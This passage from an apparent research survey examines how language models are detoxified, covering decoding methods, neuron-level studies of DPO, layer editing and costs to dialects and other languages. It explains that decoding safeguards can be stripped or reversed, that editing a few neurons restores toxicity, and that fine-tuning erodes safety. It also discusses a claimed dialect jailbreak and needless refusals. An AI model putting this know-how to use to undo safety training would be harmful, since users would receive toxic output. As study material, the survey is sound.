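| Self-debiasing | Next-token probabilities | A second run of the same model | Harmless words linked to the description disappear too |
| GeDi | Next-token probabilities, one small model | 3 times | Very unnatural wording |
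| DExperts | Next-token probabilities, two small models | 2 to 3.6 times | Repetition |
| RAD | Next-token probabilities, a reward model | 1.9 to 2.6 times | Perplexity rises |
| SASA | Final-layer vectors, labelled comments | 1.1 to 1.4 times | Perplexity rises |
| PPLM | All activations and gradients | 270 times | Perplexity rises |
| Activation steering | Activations, paired sentences | Almost unchanged | Text becomes incoherent, sometimes suddenly |
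| TIDE | Input embeddings, a toxicity scorer | 3 to 9 seconds per prompt in total | Embeddings drift away from anything the model was trained on |

The amount of computation TIDE needs depends on the prompt. On GPT-2, TIDE generates and scores nine continuations per round, and challenging prompts took 3.2 rounds on average, so it goes through nearly 30 continuations to deliver one. On Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE took 9.0 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 1.0 for RAD, although half of the prompts took 3.3 seconds or less. A chat service could hardly send that many requests to an outside scorer for each reply, and because Perspective is closing, it would need its own scorer anyway.

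Customers of a commercial API usually can't access activations or embeddings, and not every API returns token probabilities. The company that runs the model can use any of these methods. So can anyone who downloads the weights, but they can also leave the methods out. The safeguard is in the program that runs the model, not in the model file, so removing it only requires deleting a few lines of code. By contrast, undoing the further training described in the previous section requires some data and a fine-tuning run.

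Several of these methods can also be reversed to make text more toxic. In a separate experiment on sentiment, Liu and colleagues made text more positive or more negative with the same pair of models by changing the sign of $\alpha$. With the detoxifying pair, the same change would make insults more likely. Saglam and Kalogerias note that TIDE could search for the most toxic continuation, but they doubt this would be of much use to anyone, since the models they tested are base models that only continue text.

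## What does detoxification change inside a model?

Further training could make a model less toxic by destroying the mechanism that produces insults, or by leaving it in place and making the model use it less. The model writes fewer insults either way, so a continuation test cannot show which happened. If the mechanism remains, later fine-tuning may bring the insults back. Most of the evidence concerns DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

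### How an MLP layer promotes words

A language model keeps a vector for each token it processes, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs first, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, adds its own. After the last layer, the model compares the resulting vector with the embedding of every token in its vocabulary to get the logits.

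An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it responds, and a value vector $v_i$, which determines what it adds. If the residual stream is $x$, the layer adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x).$$

The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, so it has 98,304 value vectors.

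A value vector can be read as a list of words. If $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$ and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream changes the token's logit by $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$, ignoring later layers. The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so a researcher can compute it for the whole vocabulary and sort the tokens by it. The neuron promotes the tokens at the top. Suppose the product is 3 for an insult and −1 for "kind". An activation of 0.5 raises the insult's logit by 1.5 and lowers that of "kind" by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of the insult against "kind" by $e^2$, about 7.4. An activation of 0.1 multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

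### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 before and after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for value vectors of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. They first trained a linear probe on most of a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 labelled comments, and it classified 94 per cent of the remaining comments correctly. The probe is a vector that points in the direction separating toxic comments from the rest.

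The team then searched for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction and kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The closest, in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Different neurons therefore seem to promote different kinds of abuse.

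To test whether these directions affect what GPT-2 writes, the team subtracted one vector at a time from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting the layer-19 vector lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

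The DPO training data paired two GPT-2 continuations of each prompt, which was a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was the model's own most likely one, and the rejected continuation came from PPLM, which was set to steer GPT-2 towards toxicity rather than away from it. The dataset had 24,576 pairs, but training stopped improving after about 6,000. DPO lowered the average toxicity score on the challenging prompts to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3.

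Training barely changed the weights, and each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart before training. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but their activations had fallen. Since the key vectors had also hardly changed, the residual stream must have changed. Lee and colleagues found that it had shifted consistently out of the region where the toxic neurons respond.

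This shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, most of which had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive at any given moment, and GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation, which reverses the sign of what they add. If a value vector moves by −0.001 in some direction and its activation is −0.05, the change adds 0.00005 in that direction. Across 70,000 such neurons, the total is 3.5.

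A later version of the study added Llama-2-7B, where DPO also left the weights almost unchanged but reduced toxicity differently. Each neuron's activation in this model is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that can block the other. Lee and colleagues report that after DPO, these gates switch off the toxic vectors.

Finally, the team made a small change to a few toxic neurons in the detoxified GPT-2, without further training. Its toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. DPO had therefore taught the model to avoid using its ability to write toxic text, but had not removed that ability.

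The experiment is less conclusive about how DPO achieved this. The recovery proves that the toxic vectors still worked, but not that DPO had lowered the score by activating them less. The same change would probably have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too, and the study doesn't report that comparison.

### Why toxic neurons explain only part of the reduction

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They applied DPO with the same pairs to GPT-2 Medium and three newer base models, then used activation patching. In each original model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO and left everything else alone. If quieting the toxic neurons explained the effect of DPO, patching those neurons should have lowered toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

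It did not. The table gives average Detoxify scores on the challenging prompts. The toxic neurons are the 256 whose value vectors lie closest to the probe.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
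| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Original, all four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

In GPT-2, for example, patching lowered the toxicity score by 0.080 and DPO lowered it by 0.335, so patching achieved 23.9 per cent of DPO's reduction. When the team counted only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, the share was 19.7 per cent in GPT-2 and under 2 per cent in the other three models. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an abstract on the same question, reports 31.8 per cent from disabling the most toxic neurons. These percentages are rough, because a constant average is a crude substitute for a neuron that fires only just before an insult.

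To find where the rest of the reduction comes from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds in the direction of the probe, before and after DPO. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its value vector's component in that direction, and it can fall in four ways. The activations in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, but the last two columns give each group's actual share of the neurons whose contribution fell.

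| Value vector | Activation | Contribution to toxicity | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity (+2) | 0.50 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.80 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity (+2) | −0.05 → −0.08 | −0.10 → −0.16 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity (−2) | 0.50 → 0.60 | −1.00 → −1.20 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity (−2) | −0.08 → −0.05 | 0.16 → 0.10 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

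The toxic neurons in the earlier account belong to the top row. Patching every neuron in that row produced 41 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 but only 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The bottom two rows contain "anti-toxic neurons", whose value vectors point away from toxicity, and DPO raises their activations.

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity further than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma. This is not very surprising, because the groups together include every neuron whose contribution fell. The more informative finding is that between 52 and 58 per cent of all MLP neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO while the rest contributed more, so the overall reduction is a large total decrease minus a large total increase.

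A better test of the account is to reproduce the effect of DPO without running it. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons in the original models by 1 per cent each, choosing the sign of each change from the neuron's activation and the direction of its value vector. Toxicity scores fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, at least as low as after DPO in every model. The probe and Detoxify were both trained on Jigsaw's comments, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

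The account also assumes that toxicity lies along one direction. The team used three directions in GPT-2, for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual language. About three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one direction and away from it on another, so a neuron that counts as anti-toxic for swearing may promote sexual insults.

The findings about DPO may not hold for every training method. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) detoxified two small chat models, once by fine-tuning on replies that argue against hate speech and once by reinforcement learning. The toxic share of RedPajama 3B's responses fell from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. They then measured how much each word of the prompt influenced the response. Fine-tuning spread this influence more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement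 learning changed it little. The study is small and preliminary, but it suggests that similar toxicity scores can come from different internal changes.

### Attempts to locate toxicity in particular layers

If toxicity depends on so many neurons, editing a few layers should either barely reduce it or damage the model. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, edited the attention blocks, the MLP blocks or both in a few layers of five models with one to three billion weights.

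The layers were chosen by comparing the model's activations, or the size of its gradients, on toxic and neutral text. The strongest differences were in the first few MLP layers in Qwen2.5, in early layers of both kinds in TinyLlama, and in layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper's abstract places toxicity mainly in early MLP layers, which does not fit the Llama-3.2-3B result. Like the head scores in *CausalDetox*, these comparisons reflect how a model recognizes toxic text, not how it produces it.

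The main editing method changes a weight matrix $W$ using the average activation on toxic text, $t$, and on neutral text, $n$:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\frac{(t-n)\,t^{\top}}{\lVert t \rVert^2}.$$

The edit subtracts the difference between toxic and neutral activations whenever the input resembles $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose $W$ passes its input on unchanged, $t$ is $(1, 1)$ and $n$ is $(1, 0)$. At a strength of 1, the toxic input becomes $(1, 0)$, the same as the original neutral input. But the neutral input becomes $(1, -0.5)$, because it partly resembles $t$. Beniwal and Singh say neutral inputs pass through unchanged, but this is true only of inputs at right angles to $t$. At a strength of 20, the toxic and neutral inputs become $(1, -19)$ and $(1, -10)$, far from the inputs later layers were trained on.

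Two moderation models, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, judged whether the edited models' responses were unsafe. They cover categories such as violence and privacy as well as hate, so their rates are not pure measures of toxicity. These are results for edits to MLP blocks:

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Unsafe, PolyGuard | Unsafe, Llama Guard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2% → 24.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
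| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8% → 32.2% | 2.2% → 1.0% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 44.6% → 29.8% | 4.4% → 3.0% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10 | 5 | 44.8% → 38.2% | 2.6% → 2.6% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% → 0.0% | 2.2% → 0.0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

TinyLlama had the largest reduction of any model that still wrote coherent text, from 44.6 to 29.8 per cent. In the bottom row, neither classifier found any unsafe responses, but the output was incoherent, with a perplexity of 9,297. Incoherent text does not always score well, since the same strength and number of layers raised Gemma's perplexity to 1,745 and its PolyGuard rate by 21 percentage points. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because the unedited Llama model has two PolyGuard rates, 37.8 and 39.8 per cent.

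Editing only the attention blocks sometimes worsened the PolyGuard rate, by 4.6 points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama, while results from Llama Guard improved. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the edited models refused more often and that PolyGuard penalizes some refusals. They did not check this with human raters.

The paper concludes that toxic knowledge is localised, but it also finds that toxicity is dispersed across components. Its results fit the second description better, since the best coherent result required edits to ten layers and still left two thirds of the unsafe responses. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found using a different method.

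### When ordinary fine-tuning brings toxicity back

Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks a model's toxic abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test this by disturbing a detoxified model, and their evidence could support the opposite conclusion. If 10,000 neurons each shift the output by 0.001 in the same direction, the total shift is 10. If each neuron then receives a random error of 0.01, most of the errors cancel and their total is only about 1. A widely distributed change should therefore withstand random damage fairly well, though perhaps not the rounding errors of quantization, which are not entirely random. Fine-tuning is a more serious threat to detoxification because it changes many weights in a coordinated way.

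Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested ordinary fine-tuning by training six small chat models further on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. Each model then responded to 2,400 prompts: 1,000 chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 especially toxic ones from the same source, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. A hate speech classifier scored the responses, so the rates below cover a narrower category than toxicity.

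| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' post-training lowered the rate of toxic output in all four models that have a public base version. Further fine-tuning on harmless data raised it in five of the six chat models. On the especially toxic prompts, Gemma-2B's rate rose from 1.5 to 14.6 per cent.

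Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may forget their safety training, in which case each should drift back towards the rate of its own base model. Or they may take on the character of the new data, in which case their rates should become similar. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B fit the first explanation, since both returned almost to their base models' rates. Gemma-2B ended well above its base model and Llama-2 moved slightly further from its own, so neither fits. The second explanation also has some support, since the range across the six chat models narrowed from 0.6–6.3 per cent before the extra training to 5.8–8.8 per cent after it. Fine-tuning the base models on Dolly as well would help to separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

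Part of the increase could also come from quantization, because at least four of the team's fine-tuned models were, judging by their published names, built on 4-bit copies. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 has no 4-bit label in its name, and its rate also rose, from 3.9 to 6.4 per cent.

These results suggest that learned safety is fragile in most of the models, but they do not confirm Lee and Yang's explanation. The study did not examine the models' neurons, and commercial post-training involves far more than DPO on a few thousand pairs. A direct test would fine-tune a detoxified model on harmless data and check whether the shifts DPO produced disappear as toxicity returns. Llama-2-7B would be an interesting case because its toxicity did not rise here, even though harmless data had weakened its safety behaviour in earlier experiments that Hawkins and colleagues cite.

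Refusal and toxicity did not always change together in community models either. The team tested twelve popular models that other people had fine-tuned from the same six. A version of Gemma-2-2B altered to refuse less often had a toxicity rate of 0.8 per cent, against 0.6 for the official chat model. A version of Llama-2 with a similar purpose reached 10.0 per cent, against 6.3. Among models adapted to other languages, a German version of Llama-3.1 wrote less toxic text than the official one on the especially toxic prompts, and a Chinese version wrote more. None of the twelve had published safety results, so users could not have known which had become more toxic.

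## What is lost when a model is detoxified?

After DPO, more than half of a model's MLP neurons contribute less to toxicity, so the training probably affects more than insults. Researchers have found that detoxification can make a model's text less varied and make the model worse at handling language by and about minorities, discussing abuse, and working in languages other than English. Developers could avoid some of these losses, which come from a biased classifier, an overly strong setting or training data in a single language.

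### Fluency and variety

Studies of detoxification report two kinds of perplexity. One is the detoxified model's own perplexity on text written by people. The other is a second model's perplexity on text written by the detoxified model, so a low value means that the output is easy to predict. Such text may be fluent, but it may also be repetitive. Researchers therefore also count distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n words. If 25 continuations of a prompt contain 500 words, 130 of them distinct, the score for single words is 130/500, or 0.26.

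Lu and colleagues measured both in their experiments with UniDetox, which fine-tunes a model on 640 detoxifying texts from GPT-2 XL. They used LLaMA-2 7B to compute the perplexity of the output.

| Measure | Model | Before | Ordinary GPT-2 text | UniDetox, mild | UniDetox, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | OPT-6.7B | 17.3 | 21.4 | 16.6 | 10.6 |
| | Falcon-7B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 31.6 | 7.9 |
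| | LLaMA-2 7B | 8.6 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| Distinct words | OPT-6.7B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| | Falcon-7B | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| | LLaMA-2 7B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| MMLU accuracy | OPT-6.7B | 34.4% | 34.2% | 34.1% | 30.2% |
| | Falcon-7B | 39.3% | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| | LLaMA-2 7B | 41.7% | 37.8% | 37.3% | 36.3% |

In the strong setting, perplexity fell for all three models, and the share of distinct words fell by between a third and a half. The lower perplexity therefore mainly reflects more repetitive text, not better writing. In the mild setting, the share of distinct words fell by only 8 to 15 per cent, so most of the loss of variety comes from the strength of the training.

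The drop in MMLU scores has a different cause. Fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 text, with no detoxifying selection, lowered LLaMA-2's score by 4.0 points and Falcon's by 4.8, which is most of what they lost with UniDetox. Most of the drop in these two models therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on a few hundred texts from a weaker model. When Zhang and colleagues trained chat models on their own polite rewrites instead, MMLU scores did not fall.

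Human evaluations differ on how noticeable the loss of quality is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* had raters judge whether continuations were comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt, and no method changed any rating by more than 4 per cent. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers choose between a continuation from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version. More than 80 per cent found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt, and every method except further pre-training on clean text made the writing less fluent. A direct choice between two texts reveals smaller differences than separate ratings do. Xu and colleagues also used tweets as prompts, which differ from the online comments used to develop the detoxification methods.

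### Language by and about minorities

Xu and colleagues mainly tested whether detoxification harms some people's language more than others'. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: further pre-training on clean text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. Their test text included harmless tweets in African American English, a variety spoken by many Black Americans with its own grammar and pronunciation, and mainstream English versions of the same tweets. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

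PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and the gap in that loss grew less sharply, from about 1.1 to 6.0.

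Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 50 prompts in each variety also found that the detoxified models did worse on African American English than on mainstream English in topicality, fluency and style. They preferred GeDi for topicality only half as often on the African American English prompts as on the mainstream ones.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* confirms the pattern with a larger model, which the DeepMind team trained from scratch on filtered data, and shows that detoxification can create a disadvantage where the original model had none. Without filtering, average loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors was almost identical, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised it more for the actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans were easier to predict than those about European Americans before filtering, with losses of 3.46 and 3.68, but filtering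 raised their loss the most.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels on toxic comments. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake its harmless phrases for abuse. Real abuse also often targets minorities, so words such as "gay" appear more often in toxic comments than in others. A classifier that learns from these comments treats both the dialect and the identity terms as signs of toxicity. Filters then remove harmless text that contains either, and steering methods make both less likely in the output.

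A strong setting can turn a slight bias into near-total suppression. If a classifier rates a sentence as 90 per cent likely to be harmless once the word "gay" is added, GeDi would keep 90 per cent of that word's weight at a power of 1, but almost none at the recommended power of 30.

How much detoxification harms minorities therefore depends mainly on the toxicity labels and on how strongly the model is detoxified. The DeepMind team argues that less biased classifiers could ease the trade-off, and Xu and colleagues suggest better annotation. Both proposals are plausible, but neither team repeated its experiment with better labels. Xu and colleagues also warn that existing methods for removing bias from classifiers are far from perfect.

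The same classifier bias also distorts measurements of the toxicity that remains after detoxification. Strict filtering lowered the DeepMind model's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, from 0.72 to 0.22 with African American English prompts and from 0.59 to 0.14 with mainstream prompts. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects after filtering, with average toxicity of 0.02 (standard error 0.03) for African American English prompts and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) for mainstream ones. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from Perspective.

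A small rise in loss can also hide severe suppression. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

per token. A filter that rejected 99 in every 100 texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046 per token, although users would hardly ever see such a text.

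### Evidence from newer models

The clearest recent evidence concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. After a program translated the texts into African American English, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English.

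These results depend on the program's translations. Speakers of African American English had rated the program's sound-based spellings only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised unnatural text as well as dialect. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. It is therefore uncertain whether reward models generally favour mainstream English. Mire and colleagues did not test accuracy on the human-written pairs.

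By contrast, an experiment in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) suggests that safety training reduced a disparity between dialects in one model. Language models tend to answer questions in African American English with simpler text. When an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B answered such questions, its reading-ease score was 11 per cent higher than the standard version's. But that figure covers only answers to questions in African American English, and the uncensored model may write more simply for everyone.

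More dialect in the output isn't always better, either. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users felt alienated both when writing tools failed to recognise their dialect and when the tools imitated it. Some of them may prefer a model that understands the dialect but replies in mainstream English.

None of these studies repeats Xu and colleagues' comparison by measuring how a current model handles dialect before and after detoxification. They show that disparities persist, but not how much detoxification contributes to them.

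### Discussing abuse, and needless refusals

Content moderators, counsellors and historians need models that can recognise and discuss abusive language. Detoxification doesn't necessarily weaken this ability. Meng and colleagues trained a model that produced less toxic text and became better at classifying toxic comments. Filtering the pre-training data is riskier. In the DeepMind study, it lowered the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.73 for a toxicity classifier built on the model's activations.

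Discussion is more vulnerable, because classifiers often mistake quoted abuse for the writer's own. If a user asks for help after receiving a threat, a good reply may have to repeat part of it. A reward based on such a classifier would penalise this reply, and a steering method would push the model towards a vaguer one. Xu and colleagues also mention Zo, an early Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. These failures come from classifiers and rules that react to words regardless of their purpose.

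Needless refusals can come from preference training. Mire and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to have a sick dog put down. One reward model scored a supportive answer higher than a refusal when both were in mainstream English, but scored the refusal higher after a program translated them into African American English. Training with this reward model could teach a chat model to refuse such questions, but a single example doesn't show how often this would happen.

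In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) measured refusals in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B by having them complete 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish or standard English.

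Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. Most of the others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. That is a reasonable reply to half a sentence, so these failures are weak evidence of overcautious safety training. Gemma was also 7.5 percentage points more likely to evade or refuse when the user called himself Black than when he called himself White. This difference is harder to dismiss, because only one word differed between the versions of the prompt.

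Haq and Saldías also describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect makes refusals almost disappear, but their counts don't support this for African American English. There were 116 evasions with African American English, 95 with standard English and no introduction, and 630 when the user said he was Black. Leaving out the introduction therefore seems to explain most of the drop. Singlish did have an additional effect, with only 16 evasions.

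Neither study compares a model before and after detoxification. Hawkins and colleagues also found that an altered version of Gemma-2-2B refused less without writing much more toxic text. Needless refusals therefore seem to come from how developers train models to refuse, rather than from detoxification itself.

### Languages other than English

Most detoxification data is in English, but many models also write in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six base models with DPO on the English pairs that Lee and colleagues had used for GPT-2, then tested the models with RTP-LX prompts in 17 languages.

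| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
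| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

Li and colleagues attribute this carryover from English training to the toxic neurons described in the previous section. A single neuron can promote abusive words in several languages, and toxic prompts in different languages activate the same neurons. DPO reduces toxicity in all those languages by making these neurons less active. For mGPT, the effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech, perhaps because the model's representations of these languages are less similar to those of English.

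Perplexity rose in every model, and higher learning rates reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity more. Li and colleagues also tested BLOOM 7.1B on multiple-choice exams in four languages and found that its scores barely fell. But its MMLU scores were only 27 to 29 per cent before detoxification, and guessing gives 25 per cent, so they had little room to fall even if the model was damaged.

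Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether chat models still reply in the language of the prompt, which the table above doesn't directly measure. They studied 20 languages and also found that English DPO reduced toxicity in other languages. However, the models then switched languages more often and wrote worse text in languages other than English. In one example, Llama 3.1 no longer insulted the reader of a German prompt, but it didn't keep writing in German.

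Neplenbroek and colleagues scored toxicity only on continuations that stayed in the prompt's language, so those that switched to English were left out of the average. They therefore used harmless sentences to measure separately how consistently a model keeps to the prompt's language. A language's share of the pre-training data partly predicted how well the English training carried over to it. They conclude that developers should detoxify models in the languages people will use.

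Ordinary fine-tuning has given mixed results. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless English comments was ineffective against toxicity. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports that detoxification transferred between languages across 392 configurations when models were trained on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Using 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs was enough, but transfer was stronger among Indo-European languages than to others. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that English-only instruction tuning improved a model's recognition of hate speech in several languages.

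In their June 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues conclude that safety transfers unreliably between languages, and that detoxification can suppress dialect, mixed-language speech and expressions of identity. They warn that it may make text in languages with little training data more generic, formal or English-like. Their conclusion about transfer also covers refusals, which carry over less well than the reductions in toxic continuations that Li and colleagues measured. The survey relies on many of the studies above and has no meta-analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm their results.

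The damage to other languages comes largely from using only English training data, and adding data in each language should reduce it. This remedy matters most for languages with little pre-training data, but it will also be hardest to test in them. Li et al. and Neplenbroek et al. measured toxicity only in the 17 languages that both RTP-LX and Perspective cover, which leaves out most of these languages.

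## When does toxicity appear during pre-training?

Most detoxification starts from a finished model that can already write toxic text. Researchers can use checkpoints saved during pre-training to study when the model learned to write it. Models can recognise toxic statements early in pre-training, and at least one can play a cruel character on request after about 0.2 per cent of pre-training. Researchers know far less about when a model starts to write toxic text without being asked.

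### What saved checkpoints make possible

Every checkpoint is a complete model, so researchers can give each one the same prompts or train the same kind of probe on it. This only works if the developers release the checkpoints. The Pythia series has 154 checkpoints for each of its models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Amber, from the LLM360 project, has 360. The newer OLMo and Apertus series cover much longer training runs.

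In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained Amber, a model with 6.7 billion weights. They shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens, divided them into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint after each chunk, or about every 3.5 billion tokens. They ran four benchmarks on all 360 checkpoints. Scores for common sense and science questions rose steadily. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, seemed to fall, and MMLU scores fell before they rose. More pre-training does not change every behaviour in the same direction, so one cannot infer how toxicity changes from a general measure of progress.

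Amber's checkpoints are not perfectly comparable either. The team mistakenly saved the early ones at 16 bits per weight and the later ones at 32, and expects the early ones to be somewhat less accurate as a result. It also skipped four chunks of training data that made training fail, and reused the first four chunks at the end.

### How early a model can recognise toxic text

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran toxic and benign ToxiGen statements through every Amber checkpoint and recorded the activations at the last token in each of the 32 layers. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer of each checkpoint, 11,520 in total, to distinguish toxic statements from benign ones. About half of the statements were toxic, so guessing would be about 50 per cent accurate.

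Accuracy rose during the early part of pre-training and then fluctuated until the end. It was highest in the middle layers, especially around the eighteenth. OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the OLMo series, showed the same early development in its middle layers.

Some of the development may happen too early for the public checkpoints to show. Qian and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer's activations depended on the input text, and in the released checkpoints this dependence only fell. They suspected they had missed an earlier rise, so they retrained Amber from random weights on the first chunk of training data and saved checkpoints more often. They found the rise within the first 0.3 per cent of training.

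A probe indirectly measures how well a model recognizes toxicity. It learns from labelled examples, so it can use anything that correlates with the labels, including single words that would still be detectable in an untrained network's activations. Probing an untrained Amber, or giving the same task to a simple word-count classifier, would show how much of the accuracy comes from pre-training. A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how much toxic text a checkpoint writes. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, recognition improved while toxic output fell.

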